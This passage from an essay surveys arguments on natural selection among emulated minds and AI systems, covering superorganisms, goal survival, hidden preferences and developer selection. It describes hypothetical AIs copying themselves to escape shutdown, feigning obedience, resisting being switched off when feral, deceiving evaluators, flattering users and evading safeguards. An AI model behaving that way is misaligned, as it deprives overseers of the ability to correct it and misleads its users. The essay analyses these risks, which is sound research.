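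Countries could ban such practices, but a country that allowed them might quickly outgrow the rest. It might also be harder to deter. Shulman imagines a first strike that completely destroys an enemy but provokes retaliation that kills 90% of the attackers. This would be a disaster for people who care about their own survival, but a superorganism would lose only copies, which it could replace in about ten weeks if its economy doubled every three weeks.

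Shulman and Bostrom (2020) write in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that economic pressure could lead to very frequent erasure of obsolete minds, since a copy of the latest mind can immediately replace them. They suggest that minds who could have lived for a long time but die young may have an especially strong claim to resources that would extend their lives.

### Hanson's reply, and what decides the dispute

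In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that ems could get most of these gains from property rights, contracts and trade. Before being copied, an em could agree to the terms its copies would live under. Each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay to live, much as farmers have long faced starvation if their land produced too little. This would select for ems who accept such deals peacefully, but he thinks that requires much less selection than devotion to a superorganism would. Ems would need property rights anyway to stop other lineages from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same rights among copies of one em would add little cost.

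Hanson also thinks shared values are hard to achieve. He suspects Shulman of imagining values as a small file that a lineage can store once and use everywhere. In a real mind, values may be intertwined with everything else, and parts of a large system that adapt to different circumstances may develop different values. Species and organizations often enforce loyalty in small groups but achieve much less of it in large ones. Evolution has already adapted human minds for loyal teamwork, so making them more loyal might weaken something else, such as mental agility. Even ems with identical values could coordinate badly.

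He objects that constant resetting throws away what copies learn. Ems who have adapted to different jobs may be impossible to merge into one mind, and the em who is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist.

Hanson and Shulman both expect selection for accepting short working lives. In Hanson's book, most em work is done by "spurs", copies that an em makes at the start of a workday and that end or retire by the end of that day. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three but give up the chance to learn from their tasks. Hanson expects ems to see the end of a spur as something they choose not to remember, rather than as death. He and Shulman disagree about whether this acceptance has to rest on shared aims and how large the groups with shared aims would become.

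Self-concerned ems might accept short jobs if they could retire afterwards. The blog Computational Complexity (2016) describes the bargain in Hanson's book as a working life of as little as a few minutes followed by a long, slow retirement. The cost of retirement depends heavily on investment returns. If investments double every month and rents stay constant, running a retired copy forever at a thousandth of human speed costs about as much as one hour of work, so retirement would double the price of an hour-long task. At a millionth of human speed, it would add only 0.1%, ignoring the cost of memory. But if investments earned 5% a year, even the slower retirement would add about 18%, and ems who accepted deletion would have a large advantage.

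The value of resetting depends on how much of the preparation copies can share. Suppose a fresh copy is 2.5 times as productive as an em who lives a normal day, but each task needs an hour of briefing that is useless for other tasks. Resetting then gets more done if the task itself takes more than 40 minutes. If the briefing takes ten hours, the task has to take nearly seven hours, and by then the copy is no longer fresh. Saving the copy's state after the briefing solves this when a thousand copies can use the same briefing, but not for a lawyer whose every client is different.

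A lineage could avoid relying on a single template by keeping a separate one for each trade. It would then have to make sure that templates with years of different training still wanted the same things. If training changes skills but not values, Shulman's superorganisms could grow very large. If it changes both, they might be no larger than the groups Hanson concedes in a note added to his post, in which all the workers in some range of tasks are copies of one intensely trained em and coordinate a bit better as a result.

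Whoever controls the hardware can enforce a copy's agreement to be deleted by switching her off, even if she has changed her mind. It is much harder to make her work well in her last hour or to stop her from passing trade secrets to a rival. Loyalty would be most valuable in jobs where work is hard to check, such as policing, management and research. Nobody has measured how much training changes an emulation's values or how reliably tests could detect disloyalty, so the case that selection would favour accepting short lives is much stronger than the case for vast superorganisms.

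### Competition that removes consciousness or leisure

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, considers how much of human life competition might eventually eliminate. He describes two possible futures.

In "The Mindless Outsourcers", engineers learn to isolate parts of uploaded minds and connect them to parts of others. An upload who needs to do her accounts can rent an arithmetic module instead of knowing arithmetic herself. Later she rents modules for language and for decisions about her own life. Modules that follow a common standard work with more partners, so they are more profitable and spread. Uploads who prefer to think for themselves are less efficient, and competitors gradually replace them. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society in which nothing is conscious and nobody benefits from the wealth.

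In "All-Work-And-No-Fun", minds may stay conscious but lose everything that makes life enjoyable. People make art, joke, dance and fall in love because such behaviour helped their ancestors reproduce. In an upload economy, the fittest way of life might be repetitive drudgery "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure."

Bostrom wants to weaken the belief that evolution naturally leads to better things, but he doesn't predict either future. He says there is no strong reason to think these outcomes are or aren't the default. He accepts that modules might work well only when fitted to one another in a mind of roughly human size, but sees no compelling reason to be confident of this.

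Bostrom doubts that play and art would survive as advertisements of hidden qualities, the way a peacock's tail advertises health. Many such displays in nature exist to attract mates, but uploads would reproduce by copying. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly could also prove its qualities more efficiently than a poem would. And some displays are worthless in themselves, like the ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs destroyed their own property to win prestige.

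A better objection is that competition removes only what lowers output on balance. In the *Superintelligence 18* discussion, a commenter argues that poorly paid ems would still be free of hunger, pain and sickness, and would live in virtual luxury. Another replies that if luxury distracted ems from work, those indifferent to it would win. Enjoyment would thus survive or disappear depending on how it affects output. If an hour of play raises the output of the next eight hours by more than an eighth, an em who never plays falls behind. Hanson's workaholics, who tend to be married and religious, lead much fuller lives than Bostrom's drudges. Selection for enthusiastic workers might even make the work itself enjoyable. But these arguments give reason to expect only as much leisure as makes up for the work time it takes. They give little reason to expect consciousness to survive, since nobody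 knows whether productive work requires it.

### Whether only a single power could stop it

Bostrom calls minds that keep consciousness and activities worth having for their own sake "eudaemonic". He gives three reasons to doubt that they could protect themselves by spending their own money on the lives they value. More productive competitors might rob them, or influence governments to pass unfair laws. Eudaemonic minds might also change, or have descendants who want other things. If 1% of eudaemonic lineages lost their tastes in each generation and none regained them, 37% would still have them after a hundred generations and fewer than 1% after five hundred.

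His third reason is that everyone might want such minds to survive but leave others to pay for it. Suppose their survival costs $5 million and a million people would each give $10 for it. They would all be better off if everyone contributed, but no single $10 decides the outcome, so each person may spend it on something else.

Preventing harmful variants from arising wouldn't be enough. Error-correcting codes could make copying almost perfect, but minds would still change by learning, and some people alive today would already give up leisure to make more copies. Bostrom prefers to change the incentives. If outsourcing made minds 25% more productive, a 20% tax on the output of minds that outsourced would cancel the advantage, and the proceeds could subsidize eudaemonic minds. A country that did this alone would fall behind neighbours that didn't, so selection would reappear between countries.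 He concludes that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control evolution. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance, or a self-enforcing moral code.

Shulman's superorganisms could make a singleton easier to build. He describes joint inspection teams that would enforce treaties, and each team would include copies from every member's lineage. The teams would be allowed to send only short, public messages, and regular resets would erase any secrets they had learned. A country could then admit the inspectors without fear of espionage. But the same techniques could be used to staff a permanent tyranny, with a loyal copy watching each resident.

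Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton would reduce some risks while raising the chance that an oppressive regime becomes global and permanent. He treats which policies to support now as a separate question. In the Hanson and Hughes exchange, Hughes praised Bostrom's essay for looking for a remedy, but he thought most people would not want to live under a despot or a super-AI, or trust a universal moral code to stop those who broke it.

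One participant in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion proposed a less centralized system. The law would treat each lineage as one citizen with a fixed vote and a basic income, however many copies it ran. A lineage could not claim more welfare by copying itself, and one that copied itself recklessly would impoverish only itself. Critics replied that less efficient lineages would still have to defend their property against more efficient ones, and that a power strong enough to protect them all would again be a singleton.

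*Will humanity choose its future?* (Assadi, 2025) identifies three conditions that could each stop competition from taking the world somewhere almost nobody would choose: a world government, strong multilateral coordination, or a strong advantage for defenders. A world government is a singleton in Bostrom's sense, and a lasting alliance could be one too. A defensive advantage could work without a singleton. If resources were much easier to hold than to seize, eudaemonic minds could grow more slowly than everyone else and still keep what they had. Bostrom considers even this outcome a disaster, because faster-growing competitors would still reach most of the unclaimed matter and energy in space first and use it for purposes that benefit nobody.

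## Whether selection can tell final goals apart

Minds who care about more than growth might grow as fast as minds who care about nothing else, though Bostrom assumes they will grow more slowly. A final goal is something a mind wants for its own sake. Suppose one lineage of ems ultimately wants to fill the world with happy lives, and another wants only to make as many copies of itself as possible. Both need hardware, money and protection from thieves first. If they are equally capable and patient, they will make the same investments and grow at the same rate, so selection will favour neither.

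### Growing first and spending later

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano used this reasoning in *Why might the future be good?* (2013) against the fear that competition will eventually eliminate altruism. If a rival who wanted only copies of himself were expanding, an altruist who wanted the distant future to be full of happy people would gather resources too, or join with others to stop the rival, rather than spend everything on happiness now. Christiano thinks selection favours patience, so influence will pass to those who care about the distant future, whatever they want to happen in it. He expects people's long-term wishes to resemble their stated moral views more than their present behaviour does, and so expects the future to be much more altruistic than the present.

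A lineage that spends on its final goal now instead of waiting can fall far behind. Suppose three lineages each start with $1 million and earn 10% a year. The first wants only to grow and reinvests everything. The second wants happy lives but also reinvests everything for now. The third wants happy lives too, and spends 1% of its wealth on them every year. After 100 years, the first two have $13.8 billion each and the third has $5 billion. After 500 years, the third has less than 1% as much as either of the others.

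The third lineage also does worse by its own standards. It spends about $620 million on happy lives in the first century, and even if it then spent everything it had left, its total would be $5.7 billion, while the lineage that waited could spend $13.8 billion. Spending early makes sense only if happy lives become more expensive, if earlier lives matter more, or if the savings might be lost.

Christiano later gave the idea a more general form in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from proofs about board games in which the first player could adopt any winning strategy that the second player had. Christiano's assumption is that for any strategy an AI with goals that conflict with ours could use to gain influence over the long-run future, humans with similar resources have an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much. He meant it for use in arguments about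 AI safety, and he discusses ways it could fail.

Humans wouldn't have to do the work themselves. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, gives the example of parents who hire a guard to protect their children. The guard does the work, but the parents' values direct it. In the same way, an em who had lost her job to newer minds could keep her influence over the future by hiring them to manage her investments.

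Even a race to colonize space might not favour minds that care only about growth. Shulman imagines two neighbouring civilizations. The Eudaimonians want to create rich and happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand. Both send out probes that build more probes at each star. The Eudaimonians expand almost as fast as they can until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then start creating happy lives.

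Their probes have to carry instructions to do this. But any such probe already needs an AI, star maps and a vast technical library, so the instructions might add only a billionth to the data it stores. Since engines, fuel and shielding weigh far more than data storage, Shulman estimates that the extra data might slow the probe by a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind. In an endless universe, even this gap would eventually matter, because the faster probes would surround the slower ones. But the expansion of our universe puts all but the nearest few billion light years out of reach, so the probes would run out of places to colonize long before then.

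Shulman's figures are guesses, but the conclusion would hold even if they were far too low. If the stored goal slowed growth by a billionth per year, a lineage without it would still need about nine billion years to go from 1% of the total to 99%.

### Whether every other goal is a burden

The software writer Anthony Berglas argues the opposite in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*. The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named, holds that an intelligent mind could have almost any final goal. Berglas accepts that people could build an AI whose goal is to make paper clips, but he doesn't think it would last. He imagines several such AIs, one of which loses this goal through a random error and then aims only to exist. Because it no longer uses resources to make paper clips, it gradually displaces the others. He compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point,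 since a small disturbance will eventually knock it over.

In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson (2021) predicts that with enough further evolution our descendants will simply and consciously want more descendants. Evolution has left humans with a jumble of habits and desires that once served reproduction. When conditions keep changing, these may stop serving it, but a mind that knows it wants descendants can work out what will produce them. An em who works hard because she loves contract law might stay in the trade after it stops paying, while an em who wanted descendants would switch to other work.

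Hanson calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows. He thinks governments would change only the means of reproducing successfully. If a world government licensed reproduction, selection would favour whoever was best at getting licences. He sees no escape except stopping evolution, which would take something like Bostrom's singleton and might leave civilization slowly rotting. In a note added later, he allows that maximizing reproduction might sometimes serve other values too, but he doubts this would last.

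Hanson's argument works well against desires that guide behaviour directly, such as a love of contract law. It is weaker against a mind that has some other long-term goal and understands that achieving it requires descendants. Hanson writes that evolution selects for beliefs and values that lead to roughly the same *behaviour* as wanting descendants would. A mind that ultimately wants to make paper clips, and is willing to wait, would behave this way until it started making them.

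Commenters on Berglas's post objected that an AI trying to make as many paper clips as possible would delay making them if that produced more in the end, protect its goal from change, and try to destroy rivals while they were still weak. Other commenters replied that an AI might have to keep changing to compete, which could be incompatible with holding one goal fixed.

That reply is right about a weakness of waiting. Selection neither removes nor preserves a goal that has no effect on growth. A copy that has lost the goal grows just as fast as the others, so the goal's survival depends entirely on accurate copying. Stored data is easy to copy accurately. If each of three backups has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corruption, the chance that at least two fail is about three in a trillion. But backups don't solve Bostrom's problem that minds change as they learn, and a mind might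 also misunderstand its goal when it redesigns itself.

### What a goal needs to survive

Whether Christiano or Berglas is right about a particular goal depends partly on whether its holder can postpone it. An agent that wants paper clips can make them later, but an em who wants to relieve the suffering of people alive today, or to enjoy her own life as she goes along, can't put that off for a thousand years. Moral rules such as never lying apply during the competition as well as after it. Carlsmith adds the goal of protecting frail biological humans, whom a less scrupulous rival could threaten.

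A goal can also conflict with the fastest way to grow. Carlsmith imagines locusts that burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Any mind with a use for the galaxy, even turning it into paper clips, would find this absurd. Over ten billion light years, a 1% speed advantage puts the locusts 100 million light years ahead. Two civilizations with a use for galaxies could agree not to burn them, but locusts have no reason to agree because they want to burn resources. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require limits on competition from such minds, and he finds the power needed to enforce those limits frightening. Shulman's argument is more reassuring because he expects wasteful burning to add little speed once most reachable galaxies have been claimed.

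Waiting also achieves nothing unless it eventually ends. A lineage that stops growing before the others ends up with a smaller share of the total, so it can safely stop only when little is left to claim and others can't easily take what it has.

A mind must also reason well enough to wait, and Christiano thinks this explains why postponement has been so rare. Animals mostly follow short-sighted drives, so evolution had to give them direct desires for food and offspring. Organizations that value expansion for its own sake expand aggressively, while others struggle to expand as a means to other goals without compromising their values. He expects both limits to matter less once machines or organizations can plan backwards from a distant goal.

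People could lose a lot before then. Suppose humans own 90% of the world's wealth and AIs with other goals own 10%, but only a tenth of the human wealth belongs to people who care about the distant future. Once the other people have spent theirs, the AIs own 53% of what remains. Christiano describes this as a one-time advantage that leaves the later competition unchanged. Wei Dai replied in a comment on Christiano's post that even a one-time advantage could forfeit much of the universe's potential value, and that people can't copy a strategy that is too complex for them to understand. Christiano shares some of this worry, fearing that people will hand their resources to an AI with the wrong goals because it seems like a good idea at the time.

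A mind that reasons well can still be at a disadvantage because of its final goals, which affect how it responds to threats. Suppose two equally strong lineages dispute a data centre. Either can attack, with a 60% chance of capturing it and a 40% chance of destroying it. If neither attacks, a court tosses a coin. One lineage, the tolerant one, values owning the data centre at 10 and its rival's owning it at 7, since somebody would still use the hardware. The rival cares only about owning it. The tolerant lineage moves first, but it knows that if it waits, the rival will attack, because a 60% chance of owning the data centre is better than a 50% chance. Waiting is worth 4.2 to the tolerant lineage (60% of 7), attacking is worth 6 (60% of 10), and surrendering is worth 7, so it surrenders.

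Finally, copies have to keep the goal. Exact copies of an em would keep it, but human institutions often lose theirs. Christiano points out that a charitable foundation gradually takes on the values of the people it can hire. A lineage of AIs might lose its goal too. If the goal weakened by a tenth with each new model, as the preference for owls did, about 10% of its strength would remain after 22 generations.

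### When others react to what a mind wants

A goal can also affect its holder's growth by changing how others treat her. Economists study this with the *indirect evolutionary approach*, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992. In this approach, people act on their preferences, which may include fairness or spite, but material payoffs such as money determine which preferences spread.

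The prisoner's dilemma is a simple example. Two ems meet once to do business, and each can cooperate or cheat ("defect"). The table shows what an em earns.

| | Her partner cooperates | Her partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| She defects | 5 | 1 |

A selfish em always defects, because that earns more whatever her partner does. A conditional cooperator gets extra satisfaction when both cooperate, which is worth 3 to her but can't buy hardware. She therefore values mutual cooperation at 6, more than the 5 she could get by defecting. She cooperates if she thinks her partner is at least 50% likely to do the same.

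Suppose 60% of ems are conditional cooperators and partners meet at random. If all ems can see each other's types, conditional cooperators cooperate with each other and defect against selfish ems. They earn 2.2 on average, while selfish ems earn 1. If descendants are proportional to earnings, conditional cooperators make up 77% of the next generation. They would also spread from a tiny minority, since even a few would sometimes meet each other and earn 3.

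If types are hidden, conditional cooperators may still cooperate, because 60% of partners are like them. But selfish ems exploit them, earning 3.4 on average against the cooperators' 1.8. In the next generation, conditional cooperators fall to 44%, too few for cooperation to be worth the risk. Everybody then defects and earns 1. Since both types now behave the same way, selection no longer affects their shares, and the cooperative preference survives without affecting behavior.

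The prospect of future dealings can hide the difference between the types in a better way, by making cooperation worthwhile for selfish ems too. They do at least as well by cooperating as by cheating if partners who cooperate have at least a 50% chance of meeting again each time and cheating ends cooperation for good.

Visible types also give selfish ems a reason to pose as cooperators. The economist Robert Frank argued in 1987 that a conscience could benefit its owner if others could recognize it, but that selfish people would imitate the signs. If 10% of the ems in the example were selfish but looked like conditional cooperators, they would earn 3.4, while genuine cooperators would earn 2.1 and openly selfish ems would earn 1. The impostors would spread until no one trusted an em for looking cooperative.

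In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied which outcomes are stable when any preference can arise. If preferences are visible, only an efficient outcome can be stable, meaning one that gives people the most they could all get by acting alike. Otherwise, newcomers could treat everyone else just as the existing population does but do better with each other. If preferences are hidden, nobody in a stable outcome could earn more by acting differently, given what others do, so in the prisoner's dilemma everyone defects. They also found that even a slight chance of seeing a partner's preferences can make some otherwise stable, inefficient outcomes unstable.

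Visible preferences can spread even if they aren't kind. Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel showed in *What to Maximize if You Must* (2007) that in almost every game, a player can gain from wanting something slightly different from her material payoff, because of how her opponents react. Suppose two firms rent out em lawyers at no cost, and the hourly price is $12 minus $1 for every thousand hours they sell in total. If both owners want only profit, each sells 4,000 hours and earns $16,000. Now suppose one owner likes making sales, and values each hour sold at an extra $3. If her rival knows this, he cuts back to 3,000 hours while she sells 6,000, and she earns $18,000 to his $9,000. If he doesn't know and still sells 4,000, she sells 5,500, the price falls to $2.50, and she earns only $13,750.

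In this example, an owner who visibly loves sales earns more, whatever the other owner is like, so this preference would spread until both owners had it and earned only $10,000 each. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's result suggests that this might end if owners arose who competed just as hard with everyone else but held back against each other. Two such owners could sell 3,000 hours each at $6 and earn $18,000 each. Which preferences win therefore depends on which ones arise.

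Cooperation can also spread when preferences are hidden, if people tend to meet others who share their preferences. In *Homo Moralis* (2013), Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull found that selection then favours a mixture of selfishness and morality, where morality means concern for what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The weight on morality equals the degree of assortment, which is roughly how much more likely people of a rare type are to meet someone of that type than other people are.

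Suppose a few cooperators arrive among defectors in the prisoner's dilemma. They earn 3 when they meet each other and 0 otherwise, while the defectors earn 1, so the cooperators spread if more than a third of their dealings are with each other. If a few defectors later arrived in a population of cooperators, they would earn 1 from each other and 5 from everyone else, so they would fail to spread if more than half of their dealings were with each other. An em who dealt mostly with her own copies could easily meet both conditions. Selection might then favour cooperation within a lineage without producing anything as devoted as Shulman's superorganisms.

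In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge suggests that AIs could inspect each other's internal workings, which would make deception almost impossible. He argues that competition produced kindness and honesty because groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't. But he thinks such values are partly shortcuts for minds that can't calculate exactly when cheating would benefit them. AIs that could calculate this might cooperate just as often without valuing cooperation for its own sake.

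Hidden goals are dangerous when they affect what AI produces. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2023) models firms that use AI to make goods and more AI. Some machines skew production towards making more machines. Unless the AI is perfectly transparent, these machines destabilize any efficient arrangement, and the only stable outcome reduces human consumption to catastrophic levels. Their bias spreads because it directly produces more machines with the same bias, so they don't need to plan ahead as a patient paper-clip maker would.

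### How moral AI could undermine its own demand

An AI could also make its *user's* intentions credible. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, study a population of selfish people and conditional cooperators whose types are hidden. Before each encounter, everyone chooses an AI to act for them. A moral AI can only cooperate, while an unconstrained AI can cooperate or defect. Both are free, and each person sees which AI the other has chosen. Partners meet at random, interact once and can't refuse each other. The model's AIs have no preferences of their own. The human population evolves as the type that earns more gradually becomes more common.

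Ao and Wu illustrate the model with the payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma above. Without AI, cooperation requires at least half the population to be conditional cooperators. The moral AI lowers this threshold to a sixth. If a conditional cooperator uses it with another conditional cooperator whose AI is unconstrained, the partner sees that she is certain to cooperate and cooperates too. Her payoff rises from 1, for mutual defection, to 6, for mutual cooperation. With a selfish partner, it falls from 1 to 0. When nobody else uses the moral AI, the gain of 5 outweighs the loss of 1 if more than one person in six is a conditional cooperator.

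Selfish people never choose the moral AI, but they profit when others do. When 40% of people are conditional cooperators, 70% of those cooperators use it. Selfish people then earn 2.12 on average and conditional cooperators 1.31, whereas everyone would have earned 1 without the moral AI. The table continues the example, assuming that the number of descendants is proportional to earnings.

| Generation | Conditional cooperators | People using moral AI | Average earnings |
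|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 28% | 1.80 |
| 1 | 29% | 15% | 1.45 |
| 2 | 22% | 6% | 1.19 |
| 3 | 18% | 2% | 1.06 |
| Eventually | 17% | 0% | 1.00 |

Without the moral AI, conditional cooperators would have stayed at 40% of the population but would never have cooperated. The moral AI raises earnings for a few generations and then disappears, leaving fewer of the people who wanted it.

Hendrycks argued that unconstrained AIs may outcompete constrained ones because they can behave well when that benefits them while keeping their other options. In Ao and Wu's model, the moral AI attracts users because of its constraint and loses them only because it changes which people prosper.

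The table's assumption about descendants affects the speed of change but not its direction. If people inherited these preferences from their parents, three generations would take about 75 years, and developers would have replaced the AIs many times by then. The change could be much faster if people imitated whoever was doing well.

Making the moral AI harder to recognize slows the decline of conditional cooperators and stops it sooner. If people can see a partner's AI only half the time, conditional cooperators stop using the moral AI once they fall to a third of the population, which ends selection against them. A moral AI that occasionally lets its user defect has the opposite effect. If its constraint fails 10% of the time, others still trust it enough to cooperate, and its users can sometimes protect themselves or cheat, so conditional cooperators keep using it until they fall to 15.5%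 of the population.

The result depends most on the assumption that nobody can refuse to deal. Suppose people can refuse after seeing a partner's AI, and that refusing is better than being cheated but worse than mutual cooperation. Then everyone, including selfish people, might adopt the moral AI and refuse to deal with anyone who hasn't. Both types would earn 3, and selection against conditional cooperators would stop. But even with the option to refuse, the model also has equilibria in which selfish people earn more, and Ao and Wu leave open which equilibrium a real population would reach.

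## Selection by human developers and selection without them

In Ao and Wu's model, AIs spread when people choose them. Human choice matters just as much for real AIs today, because developers decide which versions to train further, release and retire.

Suppose one version of an AI lets its operators switch it off, while another copies itself onto other machines before they can. If a developer checks for self-copying and discards any version that does it, the first version spreads. If nobody checks, the second soon outnumbers the first, even if the two are equally good at their work. The dispositions that become common therefore depend on who controls copying and what they can observe.

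### Hendrycks's argument from competition

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will weaken human control over how AI evolves. He expects AIs to meet the three conditions for selection because firms will adapt agents to different jobs, new models will reuse the designs and data of older ones, and the agents that do best will attract the most buyers and imitators. He concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, since natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

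He calls an AI's behaviour selfish if it spreads the AI's own information at the expense of others, whatever the AI intends. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mother ready to mate sooner, and a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear. An AI that takes over a job and leaves a person unemployed often counts as selfish in this sense, as does an AI that helps other AIs but not humans.

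Competition makes people delegate to AIs. A company might at first check everything its advertising AI writes, stop checking after a year without mistakes, and then give the AI an open-ended goal, access to bank accounts and the power to hire staff. Hendrycks expects companies and countries that refuse to delegate to lose to those that do. Some firms will also replace the rule "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law", which gives their AI agents more options.

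Each trait he worries about would spread under different conditions. Being useful helps an AI spread if customers can judge its work, but if they can't, it only needs to appear useful. An AI that has become part of a company's daily operations may survive because it is awkward to switch off, even when a better one is available, in which case selection favours a disposition over capability.

Hendrycks argues that competition already erodes safety, citing how AI changed after 1997. That year, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by following rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero later taught itself chess from the rules of the game alone, and language models acquired abilities that their developers had not expected. At each step, developers accepted less transparency to get better performance. This is good evidence that competition selects for capability but weaker evidence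 about its effect on dispositions, since AlphaZero was no more deceptive or hungry for power than Deep Blue.

Hendrycks recommends withholding rights from AIs for several decades, because rights would limit people's influence over which AIs spread. The ems in Hanson's book would have such rights from the start.

### AI development as domestication

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich (2025) accept that AI may meet the three conditions but deny that this makes selfishness likely. Dogs meet the conditions too. Breeders have usually killed dogs that attacked people, or kept them from breeding, so many breeds became meek and obedient.

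The philosophers Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Hendrycks treats natural and artificial selection alike. A population can evolve under either, but Boudry and Friederich argue that the kind of selection greatly affects which traits evolve. Wild animals benefit from looking after themselves in almost any environment, whereas a domesticated animal's success depends on what its breeder wants.

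They also think AI evolution differs from that of wild animals in other ways. Engineers can redesign a model from scratch instead of waiting for small random changes, and they borrow ideas from unrelated models, so one design can descend from several lineages. AIs that redesigned themselves would probably also plan the changes rather than rely on blind selection. But a planned change can still help an AI spread in ways that harm people, so foresight is reassuring only if the planner's goals are acceptable to people.

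Domesticated AIs could still be dangerous. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army might breed AIs for their skill at killing. Boudry and Friederich claim only that planned selection need not favour selfishness, even when firms compete fiercely. For example, airlines compete partly on safety, and the security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards.

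These examples support their claim when a product's failures hurt the buyer, as a plane crash hurts passengers. But a firm whose AI deceives other people may profit from the deception, so its preferences as a customer would not make AI more honest. Regulation or liability would have to do that, as they helped make aircraft safer. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than nuclear reactors, because it has many more uses and engineers understand less about how it works inside.

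An AI that already wanted to survive might see what its developers were looking for and pretend to be obedient. Boudry and Friederich reply that this scenario assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. For selection to produce that selfishness, each generation of AIs would have to be slightly more selfish than the last, without developers noticing and selecting against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect this.

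Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks about AIs that "go feral", or reproduce without human supervision. They expect that such AIs would seek dominance and resist being switched off if they competed with one another for many generations.

### How accurately people must choose

People can select AIs only for traits they can detect. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* models AIs that grow more slowly if they help people, but whose users may restore them after failures or give them extra resources. If users don't direct this support accurately enough to the AIs that help them, selection favours AIs with no alignment at all, even if AIs cannot recover from failures on their own.

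A much simpler calculation shows why. Suppose helping people reduces an AI's growth by 2 percentage points a month, and people add 10 points to the growth of any AI they judge helpful. If they judge correctly with probability *p*, helpful AIs spread when

10p − 2 > 10(1 − p)

or when *p* is above 60%. If the reward is only 3 points, people must be right more than 83% of the time. If it is less than 2 points, even perfect judgment isn't enough. Without human support, the unhelpful AIs always spread, which is the feral case.

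People may also reward the wrong thing. In Harris's model, if deceiving human evaluators adds to an AI's fitness, selection increases both capability and deception. For example, suppose a developer has many candidate models whose usefulness and flattery are uncorrelated. The developer keeps the 10% with the best user ratings, and users reward both traits equally. The chosen models will on average be 1.24 standard deviations above the mean in both usefulness and flattery. If the developer used an objective test of usefulness instead, the chosen models would on average be 1.75 standard deviations above the mean in usefulness and no more flattering than the rest. Harris suggests using objective criteria to reduce the risk of selecting for deception.

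Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, gives each belief in a population of models one value for how well it scores on an alignment test and another for how much good it actually does. His simulations show how repeated testing can make deceptive beliefs universal.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* predicts that AIs will become submissive flatterers rather than tyrants, because users choose AIs that satisfy their desires. It warns that such AIs could still harm users by confirming their unrealistic beliefs and making those beliefs more extreme.

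### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI*, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels call an AI system evolvable if its components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. In their "breeder" scenarios, people control reproduction and decide what counts as success. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in an open environment without human control.

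Developers already use evolution the way breeders do. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* lists Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, which repeatedly vary prompts and keep the best ones, and AutoML-Zero, which evolved short programs that rediscovered basic ideas in machine learning. The older program Tierra is closer to an ecosystem. Its digital organisms copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and parasites evolved among them, though only inside a sealed environment.

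A system needs several abilities to move from the first kind of evolution to the second. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter responding to the PNAS paper, propose that regulators check for five:

- It can start new instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools, code or *adapters* (small sets of weights added to a model) can persist and pass to later versions.
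- It can vary them, for example by rewriting its prompts or merging models.
- Something makes some variants spread more than others, such as test scores, market success or skill at avoiding detection.
- It has access to the outside world, for instance through a browser or rented cloud computers.

Rana and Singh want developers to record each agent's ancestry, and would forbid agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision. An agent that improves its own prompt during a task has some of these abilities, but it doesn't start a lineage if its developer deletes the changes afterwards.

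In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry welcomes the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but doubts that AI is close to becoming an ecosystem. Müller and his co-authors had pointed to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents modify themselves, as a step in that direction. Boudry replies that its agents produce offspring only if they do well on coding tests that people chose.

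The two sides also disagree about openly available models, which anyone can copy and modify. The PNAS paper compares this to ecology because thousands of users and companies choose which versions to keep. Boudry compares it to medieval farming, where many people bred crops for their own purposes. He thinks this variety of purposes makes it less likely that all AIs will become selfish, just as different breeders produced very different dogs.

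Müller and his co-authors add that a developer may select for docility while social media platforms select for engagement and criminals for skill at evading safeguards. Boudry still considers this domestication, but by people with bad intentions. Whatever it is called, if criminals copy the models that evade safeguards best, evasion will become more common among the models they use. Selection by criminals still has one check that an ecosystem lacks, because criminals have no reason to keep an AI that stops obeying them.

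### Whether selecting for capability weakens control

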